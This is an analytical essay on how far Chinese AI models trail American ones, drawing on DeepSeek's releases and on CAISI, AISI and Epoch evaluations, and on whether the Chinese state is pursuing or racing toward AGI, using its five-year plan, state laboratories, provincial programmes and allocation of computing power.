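The second claim was that Chinese developers depended on research from abroad. The essay compared them to a slower cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream. This has partly held up. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *DeepSeek* (Froman, 2025), noted that DeepSeek could build on open-source models and on the outputs of closed ones such as OpenAI's. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories are close to the frontier because of their talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic competes with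 these laboratories and favours tighter controls, and several of them deny the charge.

DeepSeek also did original work. Sebastian Elbaum, another of the Council's fellows, noted that it programmed chips at a low level to get around limited bandwidth and used reinforcement learning without human intervention. Dependence is a reason to doubt that China will take the lead, as the essay said, but a country that depends on the leader's work can still follow close behind.

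The claim about chips has held up best. The authors had found 17 Chinese models trained on Nvidia chips and only three trained on Chinese chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 also relied on Nvidia chips, made for China to comply with export rules. In March 2025, Fortune reported a CSIS estimate that only about 20% of the advanced chips made by SMIC were usable, although the Financial Times had put the figure for Huawei's AI chips at 40%. Chinese developers still wanted Nvidia's chips in November 2026. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had reportedly delayed releases because it was losing access to Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

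The essay missed how much developers could do with fewer chips. By Epoch's estimates, training R1 took about a fifth as much computing power as training GPT-4, yet R1 was clearly the better model. Some of that improvement came from methods that had advanced everywhere in the meantime.

Finally, the authors thought China's censorship was a poor fit for language models. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that Chinese models weren't even allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine recall the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Roach (2023) had raised a similar objection a month earlier. The censorship has continued, and DeepSeek's chatbot refuses to answer questions about Tiananmen (Engelsberg Ideas, *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems*). But it did not stop Chinese developers from building models that are very good at maths and code. Capability tests rarely include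 questions about Chinese politics, so they don't measure how censorship affects people who ask about it.

The essay allowed that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner", but warned Americans against repeating the missile gap, when they overestimated the Soviet arsenal. The essay itself underestimated Chinese AI by overstating how far it lagged.

### What happened in January 2025

Even China's AI community rarely mentioned DeepSeek before December 2024, according to *DeepSeek* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). This makes it harder to blame foreign analysts for overlooking the company, though its ambitions were public. That December it released V3, a general language model. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering.

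DeepSeek published R1's weights (the model's parameters), so anyone with suitable hardware could run it without paying the company. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* describes two other attractions. DeepSeek released smaller versions that could run on a personal computer, and users could read R1's whole chain of reasoning, whereas OpenAI showed only a summary for its reasoning model, o1.

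In *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, Mok put R1 on a par with o1, and V3 on a par with OpenAI's GPT-4o, at a small fraction of the price. Epoch AI's index puts R1 slightly below o1, though their margins of error just overlap. R1 scored 139.3, compared with 136.6 for o1-mini, from September 2024, and 142.7 for o1, from December 2024. Those two American models were four months and one month old when R1 came out.

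On 27 January Nvidia lost 18% of its market value, or $589 billion. Investors feared that if a Chinese start-up could imitate the American giants with weaker chips, the whole American industry was overvalued. Technology shares recovered some of their losses later that week.

Many commentators called the release a "Sputnik moment". Williams (2025) wrote in *Winning the Defining Contest* that narratives of American leadership in AI had "collapsed". The state-run China Daily praised a Chinese model that could surpass ChatGPT, although Adam Segal, also of the Council, observed that nobody in China was saying the competition was over. His colleague Rush Doshi divided American opinion into "downplayers", who suspected that DeepSeek had a secret supply of advanced chips, and "hypers", who thought it had overcome the shortage through innovation.

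The sceptics had clearly been wrong about how far behind Chinese developers were. Ding, Xiao and Toner had told Americans not to fear an "imminent Chinese surge", but 19 months later a Chinese company was only one to four months behind. Engelsberg Ideas concluded more broadly that China's mostly private technology sector was far more dynamic than Westerners had recognised.

But people who concluded that America had lost its lead were also wrong, and this became clearer over the following months. Four Chinese models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, released between July and December 2025, scored about 145 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November. The gap between the best Chinese and American models was now about nine points, up from about three when R1 was released.

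Official American tests gave similar results. NIST, the federal standards agency, found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the best American ones. In November 2025 its testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model to date, though still behind the American leaders (CAISI 2025). The centre also saw growing depth in the Chinese industry, with more companies reaching the domestic frontier, which an analyst who looked only at the lag would miss.

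### How far behind are Chinese models now?

The newest figures come from several kinds of source. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro that spring. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* That month, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) measured Moonshot's Kimi K3 on two indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* In November, Tom's Hardware reported estimates from Epoch and from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

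| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to December 2025 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subject areas | About 8 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | About 1.5 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's index | About 5 |
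| Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models, September 2026 | 3 to 6 |
| Epoch, reported by Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 |

The broad measures suggest that in 2026 the best Chinese models were about five to eight months behind. Graylin gives one of the lowest estimates, two to three months, and cites rankings of the most-used models. Usage also depends on price, so it is weak evidence of capability.

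CAISI's method shows what such a number means. It borrows a technique from school testing, item response theory, that treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model has a capability θ and every task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model completes the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

so a model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then looks for the date when American models had the same capability. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older.

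DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was about level with American models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference between DeepSeek's account and CAISI's. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro came within seven percentage points of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 on every science and mathematics test. It was much further behind on tests that developers had less chance to see, scoring 44% on a private programming test, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5, and 46% on a largely private set of abstract puzzles, compared with 79%. It also scored 32% on hard cybersecurity problems, compared with 71%.

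CAISI's estimate is more credible than one based on tests that DeepSeek chose. CAISI is part of a government that wants America to stay ahead, which is a reason for caution, but it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results. It also reported a finding that favoured DeepSeek, that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

Even independent indexes can disagree. scaling01 points out that 58% of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems. He thinks it measures everyday usefulness well but general capability poorly. Kimi K3 was one and a half months behind American models on that index and about five months behind on Epoch's, which accounts for how hard each test is. By his extrapolation, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but never on Epoch's. By late November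 2026, the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model 47. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime, but with a gap that large, Chinese models don't look likely to take the lead within a year.

Percentages can mislead too. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that the American lead had fallen to a record low of 3%, from 15% earlier in the year. That was the gap on a single test, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Only three of the top 15 models on that test were Chinese. Converting a score gap into months requires knowing how quickly scores were rising.

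All the lags in the table are backward-looking: they measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. It is harder to estimate how long Chinese developers will take to match today's American models. By scaling01's trend lines, they would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, in March 2027. That lag of 11 months is about twice the backward-looking figure. Tom's Hardware's headline figure of "up to nine months" is also partly a forecast. It depends on whether tighter rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation slow Chinese developers down.

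### Why a lag for open models is not a lag for China

AISI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service. It was not trying to measure what Chinese developers could do. AISI cares about the gap between open and closed models because users can strip the safeguards from an open model and its developer can't withdraw it. Defenders can use the lag to estimate how long they have before capabilities now confined to closed models become available without those protections.

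Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as a four-month-old American model on AISI's set of 70 short cyber tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a five-month-old one. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. On AISI's harder test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older, which is the upper end of the published range for the lag. But V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that hadn't been at the frontier even when it was new, so V4 Pro's lag on this test was longer than the published range suggests.

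These results can differ from China's lag in at least three ways:

- Some Chinese models are closed. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through its own service, and a closed Chinese model could be ahead of every open one. In 2025 this made little difference, because Qwen3-Max scored almost exactly the same on Epoch's index as Alibaba's best open model.
- Some open models are American. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored slightly higher than R1. If an American company released the best open model, the open lag could shrink while China's stayed the same.
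- Developers in both countries may have better models that they haven't released. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from February 2026, about six weeks before its launch.

Epoch AI found that the best open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. When the best open model is Chinese, as it was on AISI's tests, China's released models can't be further behind than this gap, because a closed Chinese model could only shorten China's lag. Epoch AI's seven-month average for China doesn't contradict this, because it covers 2023 to 2025.

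AISI also warned that its results covered only cyber skills and didn't predict whether open models would repeat the big jumps that two American models had made in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) provided an early test. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models averaged 28.5. On 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code, K3 never gained full control, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20. K3 was clearly better than earlier open models, but still far behind in the area where American models had just improved most. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the pattern.

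### Computing power, price and adoption

Measures of computing power make America look much further ahead, but computing power is only an input. Epoch estimates that training Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took nearly 90 times as much computing power as training R1, yet Grok 3 scored slightly lower. A large advantage in chips therefore doesn't guarantee a better model. But a country's chips do determine how many copies of a model it can run, and how fast. As scaling01 notes, in an all-out contest it would matter whether a country had a million of the newest chips or only older ones.

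Chinese models have a price advantage. One attempt at AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's older Claude models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek completed fewer steps, but a user who doesn't need the best model might reasonably choose it.

Jin and colleagues found mixed evidence of adoption when they traced models through software projects, research papers and patents. American and Chinese researchers used Chinese open models at similar rates, but those models were almost absent from American patents. Jin and colleagues think the models play a larger role than the patents show, because companies may not want to disclose that they use Chinese technology. Widespread use can give Chinese developers influence over the tools that others build on. It doesn't show that their models are the best, since people often choose open models for being adaptable and cheap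 to run.

Confusing these measures leads people to think China has caught up when it hasn't. TIME's *How China Caught Up on AI* bases its case for a Chinese victory more on scale and adoption than on breakthroughs. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian observes that Chinese models consistently trailed in evaluations over the past year, while commentators kept describing China as catching up or even winning. She attributes this to a habit of treating ambitions as achievements, resources as useful capabilities and single examples as representative.

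### What critics and the authors said later

The LessWrong post *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* never mentions the Foreign Affairs essay, which was a much better target than the podcasts and tweets it quotes. The poster also overstated China's progress, insisting in the comments that China had "obviously caught up". Another commenter said that China had never been appreciably behind, citing WuDao 2.0's parameter count. Ding, Xiao and Toner had explained two years earlier why that number was misleading.

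The more careful replies defended the people quoted. One commenter argued that they had mostly predicted that China would not be the first to build dangerous AI because it was short of computing power, and that nobody had denied it could follow quickly. That defence doesn't work for the essay, which had put China years behind. Another commenter pointed out that almost nobody had heard of DeepSeek before V3, so a correct prediction would have been that some unknown laboratory would soon do something great. That fairly excuses analysts for not naming DeepSeek, but it doesn't justify confidence that nobody in China would catch up soon.

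Ding told Vanian (2019), in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, that people exaggerated China's prowess, when the conventional wisdom was that China was close to leading the world. He made a similar argument before the 2024 election in ChinaFile's *The U.S. May Be Overstating China's Technological Prowess*. Both interviews came before R1's release, and it is unclear whether Ding, Xiao or Toner has since publicly revised the estimate of two or three years.

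### Did the alarmed forecasts do better?

Eric Schmidt forecast in 2017 that China would be ahead by 2025. In December 2025, DeepSeek's newest model scored about the same on Epoch's index as Google's best model had in March, which put China about eight months behind. Schmidt's error in months was no larger than that of Ding, Xiao and Toner's essay, even though he was forecasting eight years ahead and they were describing the present. But they were right about who led and he was wrong, which matters more to a government than the exact size of the gap.

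Kai-Fu Lee, who wrote *AI Superpowers* (2018), made a vaguer forecast. Roach recalls him telling students at Yale in late 2019 that America was about to lose its advantage in discovery to China's advantage in implementation. Seven years later American developers still had the best models, so the forecast about discovery looks wrong if "about to" meant within a few years. His argument about implementation may still prove right, as may Allison and Schmidt's similar warning, because both depend on how widely each country uses AI.

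## Did analysts understate what the Chinese government wants from AI?

Many analysts said that China wasn't racing to build AGI, and their claim has held up well. A stronger claim, that Beijing had little interest in AGI, was already doubtful when people made it. Racing would mean putting AGI ahead of other goals and concentrating chips, money and people on building it before the United States does. Interest in AGI requires much less, perhaps a few institutes, some grants and a mention in a government plan.

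### The case that Beijing wants diffusion

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, called the race narrative "The Most Dangerous Fiction" in a 2025 essay. He disputes the idea that China is already racing for a decisive lead in AI, and he fears that American talk of a race could start one. But he does think such a lead is possible. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes a passage in which he finds it "plausible" that AI will one day let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

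He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, gave their evidence in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and thought that current methods were promising but probably inadequate. The leadership had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Beijing wanted AI to help the economy move away from cheap exports. In April 2025 it had also passed a law promising private companies stronger rights, whereas a crash programme would probably need more state control. The article in The Wire China said only that China was not "presently" racing. A year later, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) likewise wrote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

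Matt Sheehan of Carnegie and Kyle Chan of Brookings also think that Beijing cares more about adoption than about AGI. Graham Webster, whose DigiChina project at Stanford translated the 2017 plan, co-edited a forum of specialists on the new five-year plan in March 2026. Most contributors who wrote about AI described a programme for spreading it through industry.

Eric Schmidt's change of view was more surprising. In March 2021, the month his commission reported, he appeared on a Hoover Institution podcast called *Eric Schmidt Talks About The Great Sino-US Tech War*. In August 2025 he and Selina Xu, who researches China and AI, argued in The New York Times that Americans should stop obsessing over AGI. *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, grouped their article with one Webster had just written for WIRED about the strategy of cutting off China's chip supply,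 and described both as signs that Washington's old consensus was breaking up.

Schmidt's views had changed less than this suggests. That December, in *How the U.S. Can Lead*, Schmidt (2025) still wrote that AGI "could shift the global balance of power". Amadori and colleagues record that he also co-wrote a strategy paper that year, which compared a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. His earlier article was mainly a complaint about American priorities, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders want.

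### The case that it wants AGI as well

Johnson argued in October 2025 that Beijing's strategy rests on frontier research and adoption, which support each other. Adoption brings in revenue and makes the Party look competent, while research gives it control of the technology. On this view, Beijing's push for adoption doesn't show that it is indifferent to AGI. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the two as alternatives, but it makes Johnson's thesis hard to test, because he can count a target for AI in factories as part of the pursuit of AGI.

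William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang answered Schmidt in "China's Artificial General Intelligence", an article for CSET. They agreed that American companies had focused too narrowly on large language models and that China was ahead in diffusion, but objected that China had "by no means de-emphasized" AGI.

They think Western analysts missed China's pursuit of AGI because they were watching for the American version of it. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, collected statements by leading Chinese scientists who doubt that language models alone will reach human-level intelligence. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), compared China's progress on such models to climbing Everest when the goal is the Moon. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, still expects gains from making models bigger but thinks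 that they must also be "embodied in the world". These scientists favour two other routes:

- Brain-inspired AI copies features of real neurons, such as the timing of their signals.
- Embodied AI learns by acting in the physical world, or in a realistic simulation of it, and observing the results.

To see whether these doubts also appeared in research, they searched for papers from 2021 onwards that mentioned both AGI and language models and had mainly Chinese authors. They found 78, rejected 15 as off topic and picked out 24 as examples of work on the models' weaknesses. These examples are weaker evidence of doubt than the scientists' statements, because they include papers that someone who fully believed in language models could have written, such as a survey of how models learn from examples in a prompt and a paper on more efficient ways to fine-tune models.

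These views may also reflect self-interest. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the Chinese argument against language models "self-serving" and says that China is concentrating on the physical economy "by choice or by necessity". China is short of chips but has many factories, so it has good reason to hope that intelligence will come from robots. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, makes the same point but adds that Americans, who have the chips, have a similar reason to believe in computing power. Neither bias settles the technical question, and embodied AI may still work.

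### What does 通用人工智能 mean?

The dispute over Chinese policy documents often depends on one term, 通用人工智能. The first two characters mean "general" or "general-purpose", and the rest means "artificial intelligence". A translator can therefore read the same Chinese plan as aiming at human-level machines or at versatile software.

Hannas and Chang told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that the question of whether the Chinese term meant AGI was settled. Pei Wang, a colleague of the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, had proposed the Chinese term for the concept that Goertzel popularised in English as AGI. Goertzel preferred Wang's word order but thought people would misunderstand the abbreviation "GAI". Hannas and Chang's team had read thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that writers used the two terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

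The writer Johanna Costigan disagrees. In *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a DigiChina forum she edited with Webster, she translates the term as "general-purpose" AI. She thinks it describes how many uses a tool has, while American definitions of AGI usually describe a human-like intelligence.

The term's origin isn't enough to decide between them, because officials don't always use a word as its inventor did. Their usage varies, sometimes within one document. In May 2023 Beijing's city government called for "large models and other general artificial intelligence technology systems". Large models already existed, so here the term covered current technology. But the same measures called for "exploring new paths" to general AI through brain-inspired and embodied systems, which sounds like a search for something new. That December, more than 120 enterprises took part in Inner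 Mongolia's contest for innovative applications of general AI. Nobody had built human-level AI, so the term presumably didn't mean that here.

The State Council's 2017 plan is also ambiguous. It listed "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" among its research topics, which Johnson treats as an early sign of interest in AGI. He also writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term, although the phrase he quotes contains it. Qian thinks readers could safely take the phrase to mean general-purpose AI.

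Costigan argues that this reading no longer works for the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026. In her translation, the plan says that China should "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The plan's next sentence promotes "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型), which would be largely redundant if the first phrase already meant general-purpose models. Costigan takes the word "pathways" as a sign of a longer-term goal, which fits AGI better than the general-purpose tools that Chinese companies already sell.

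Hannas and Chang are therefore probably right about scientists and the newest national plan, but they can't assume that every local programme with the term in its title aims to build a machine as capable as a person.

### What did Xi tell the Politburo?

Xi Jinping has led two study sessions on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body of about two dozen people. At the first, in October 2018, he called AI a key lever for winning the global competition in technology and urged scientists to "bravely venture into the uncharted zones" of the field. In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, he told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage".

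Johnson reads the 2018 speech as "a blueprint that presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used" and the 2025 session as a tacit endorsement of AGI. These are among his weakest arguments. A leader who wanted better chips, robots and software would also ask for breakthroughs in basic theory. And if a speech is evidence of AGI ambitions whether or not it uses the term, no speech could count against the thesis.

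At the same 2025 session, by Johnson's own account, Xi also called for companies to lead a system of innovation that would upgrade traditional industries and open up new ones. This fits the diffusion view, but it doesn't show that Xi had rejected AGI either.

Xi's choice of Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, to brief the Politburo session in 2025 is more informative than Xi's slogans. Qian reports that Zheng thinks an AGI must sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to them, as well as process data. Three months later, Zheng described systems that break a goal into tasks, act, and use the results to refine their own behaviour. The Politburo had therefore heard from someone who takes AGI seriously, but it doesn't follow that he persuaded anyone or that AGI took up much of his briefing.

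### The AI+ plan and the five-year plan

The State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025 is the best single document supporting the diffusion view. It mentions neither America nor competition, and its main targets are adoption rates. According to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, the plan aims for 70% integration of AI in six key areas by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

Johnson says that the plan "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". His evidence is that it promotes scientific models, software agents and companies built around AI, but none of the passages he quotes contains the Chinese term for AGI. He makes a similar leap from a June 2025 meeting at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, where officials discussed "general large models" for manufacturing. He concluded that AGI had entered "the operating system of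 national industrial strategy", but a government can encourage factories to use large models without pursuing AGI.

But a plan for diffusion can fund AGI research. Qian found that state-backed laboratories were interpreting the AI+ plan "creatively" to justify this work, for example by describing it as research on agents or on AI for science. So the plan's wording is good evidence of the central government's priorities, but not of how researchers use the money.

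The five-year plan names AGI, which makes it the strongest document for the view that analysts understated Beijing's aims. It also shows how much more Beijing cares about AI in general than it did five years earlier. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing for DigiChina, counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan. He also noted military language such as "storm heavily fortified positions" and references to "fierce international competition". These phrases are evidence against the claim that only Americans describe AI as a contest.

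The plan gives little space to AGI. Its summary does not mention AGI, and neither does the government's 2026 work report, which set priorities for the year. The plan calls for China to "seize the commanding heights" of industrial applications and "accelerate breakthroughs" in basic theory and core technology, but only to "explore" AGI. Wu Zhaohui, a senior science official, had used the same cautious verb in March 2024, when he said that China must explore general AI "in multiple ways". By 2026 AGI was an official research aim, but nothing in the plan's wording suggests that it was the top priority.

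### State laboratories

BIGAI is the clearest evidence that the Chinese state funds people who want to build AGI. Beijing's city government and the national science and education ministries backed its creation in 2020. Its mission is to build agents with the core mental abilities of humans, which is clearly what it means by AGI. Its founder, Zhu, was previously a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. He argues for "small data, big tasks", meaning that AI should learn a lot from little information, as people do.

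Hannas and colleagues found related work in Wuhan. In May 2021 an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a local development zone announced a general AI platform for the city's industry. In November 2022 researchers led by Peking University set up another institute there, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator". It works roughly like this:

1. The simulator combines data on individuals, groups and public services.
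2. It uses the data to build a virtual society of millions of people in a 3D simulation.
3. Software agents interact there, and the developers use the results to predict the long-term effects of different decisions.
4. The AI learns from these interactions. Its developers expect it to become more general as it does, and then to help run the city better.

They warn that such a system could be used for surveillance and censorship. One intended use is monitoring how the population moves, and researchers at Tsinghua University have used similar software to study the spread of inflammatory messages. A government might want the simulator for these purposes even if it never led to AGI.

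Hannas and colleagues go further and call AGI China's "national goal". They also say that DeepSeek's success confirmed a race with the United States. For the claim that the national government shares DeepSeek's aim, they cite the company's description of itself and an earlier CSET paper on Chinese institutions, neither of which is a government statement. Their report contains better evidence. In January 2025 the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research, published a guide for AGI projects with a section on "humanlike cognitive learning". The guide shows that a national agency was paying for AGI research more than a year before the five-year plan.

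The scale of the Wuhan effort doesn't suggest a race, at least by American standards. The city's AI computing centre had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024. American Affairs treats 190,000 petaflops in Guizhou province as roughly equal to 47,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 4 petaflops per chip. At that rate, the Wuhan centre was equal to about 100 H100s. All the city's computing centres together were projected to have 30,000 petaflops in 2025, equal to about 7,400 H100s. The conversion is rough, because sources may rate chips at different levels of precision. But even if it is off by a factor of four, the centre is tiny next to xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, which has computing power equal to roughly 190,000 H100s.

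Hannas and his co-authors would reply that embodied AI may not need so much computing power. If they are right, Wuhan could matter despite its size, and a count of chips would not show its importance. But their argument depends on an unproven theory of intelligence.

### What are the provinces after?

Several local governments have launched AGI programmes. Beijing issued its AGI measures in 2023. Anhui had a three-year action plan for general AI and co-hosted a national competition that drew more than 300 teams, some of which could win provincial subsidies worth millions of dollars. In April 2025 Shanghai listed embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence as branches of AGI.

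Johnson sees these programmes as experiments on behalf of the central government, which later adopts what works. Hannas and colleagues make a similar argument about Wuhan, where at least two earlier national projects began. China does often make policy this way, and the five-year plan's call to explore AGI came after the local programmes.

Local officials, however, have their own motives. American Affairs explains that they win promotion by showing visible results in fields Beijing favours, so they copy fashionable projects and bid against each other for companies. Xi complained about this in July 2025, asking whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. His complaint suggests that he was not running a national race to AGI through the provinces.

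*Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026), a statistical study, suggests that the provinces in Johnson's story are unusual. It used software trained to judge whether one Chinese policy directive continued, broadened, narrowed or reversed another, and applied it to AI policy up to 2024. The direction changed in 9.7% of pairs of national directives but only 1.6% of provincial pairs, since provinces mostly carry out what the central government has decided. The study singles out Anhui, at 15.5%, and Beijing, at 8.4%, as exceptions.

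Anhui and Beijing are also two of Johnson's main examples. Because they change course more often than other provinces, their AGI programmes are weaker evidence of orders from the central government. The study covered AI policy in general, so it can't show who thought of the AGI programmes. The programmes could still be pilots that the central government quietly encouraged.

### Has the state centralised computing power?

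A state racing to AGI would probably put its best chips in a few places and reserve them for its strongest developers. China is coordinating its computing power, but mostly for other purposes.

Since 2022 the government has been linking the crowded east of the country to data centres in the west, where electricity and land are cheap. The new five-year plan continues work on a national network that sends jobs to data centres with spare capacity. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that the aim is to get more out of scarce hardware. Such a network helps many customers share machines, which is very different from giving the machines to one team for one enormous model.

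Local governments spread computing power even more widely through vouchers that typically cover 30% to 60% of the cost of renting it. Most vouchers are worth $140,000 to $200,000, although Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. The national AI investment fund started with 60 billion yuan, about $8.2 billion, and has matching requirements for provinces. This is serious industrial policy, but it is poorly suited to winning a race that depends on the largest training runs.

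Two plans for large computing clusters, however, are some evidence of a race. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society noted that the five-year plan also "explores" building ultra-large clusters. In November 2026, three central agencies issued a roadmap that calls for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator cards, according to *China's 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026). A cluster of 10,000 cards would have about a twentieth of the computing power of Colossus, even if every card matched an H100. Larger clusters would be stronger evidence of a race, especially if the state decided who could use them.

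### What do company leaders want?

The heads of several Chinese companies say openly that they want AGI, so an analyst who said that nobody in China wanted it would have been wrong. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said that the company is betting on three routes to AGI: mathematics and code, natural language, and models that also handle images and sound. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. The heads of Moonshot and Zhipu have also made AGI their mission.

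Executives have commercial reasons to talk this way. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, described his path to AGI in an interview shortly before the company went public. Others disagree, including Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, who says that China should use AI to solve practical development problems.

Johnson treats the companies as partners in a single state-directed project. But Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management wrote for DigiChina that the state "is not directing firms to build specific models". It influences them through subsidies and government contracts, which make it cheaper to do what Beijing wants, such as using Chinese chips. So Liang can want AGI and use state support without carrying out a government order.

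The aims of companies and the state could become harder to separate. Ben Murphy of CSET noted that the new five-year plan gives leading companies more say in national technology decisions and more freedom to choose their technical approach in state-funded projects. If the companies that benefit want AGI, they could steer state money towards it without any decision by the Politburo.

Chinese developers may also do work that Americans associate with AGI without calling it that. Many people in Silicon Valley expect AGI to come from AI that writes code and improves its own successors. Qian gives two Chinese examples. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, claimed in 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, which other Chinese developers consider purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was generating 80%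 of its new code. Neither described this as a step towards AGI through self-improvement. Both claims come from the developers, but if they are even roughly right, counting how often Chinese documents mention AGI is a poor way to measure progress towards it.

### What officials said in late 2026

Chinese officials' recent public statements have mostly been about adopting AI. On 3 November 2026, officials at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, said the country would deepen AI+ through 2030 to create new sources of growth, as China Daily reported in *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). A month later, Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) quoted the same agency on its priorities, which included mining, work at heights and disaster response. The agency also claimed AI had reached more than 80% of key industries.

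That number is hard to reconcile with another official one. Wei Wei, a director at the industry ministry, told a conference in early December that just over 30% of large manufacturers used AI. The two figures probably measure different things. They are better evidence of what officials want credit for than of how widely Chinese industry uses AI.

Milliyet's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı* (2026) reports that Wei also said the ministry would plan ahead for brain-inspired AI and for world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action. Many Chinese scientists see both techniques as routes to AGI, so his remark supports Hannas and Chang's view that such research has official backing. But he mentioned them alongside chips, algorithms and factory applications, and the ministry could want world models simply to make better robots.

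In October the State Council's general office issued 18 tasks for protecting employment as AI spreads, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай публикува насоки за насърчаване на заетостта*. They include training in digital skills, better job services and stronger social insurance. These measures suit an economy in which most people still work, which suggests that officials aren't planning around AGI arriving soon.

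### Which evidence would settle it?

Xi's speeches, the local programmes and the companies' statements are consistent both with a Chinese state that is racing to build AGI and with one that has no interest in it. BIGAI, the science foundation's guide and the 2026 plan suggest that the state has some interest, but the AI+ targets and the way the government shares out computing power suggest that it isn't racing. None of this rules out a secret programme, but one on the American scale would need so many chips and so much electricity that it would be hard to hide.

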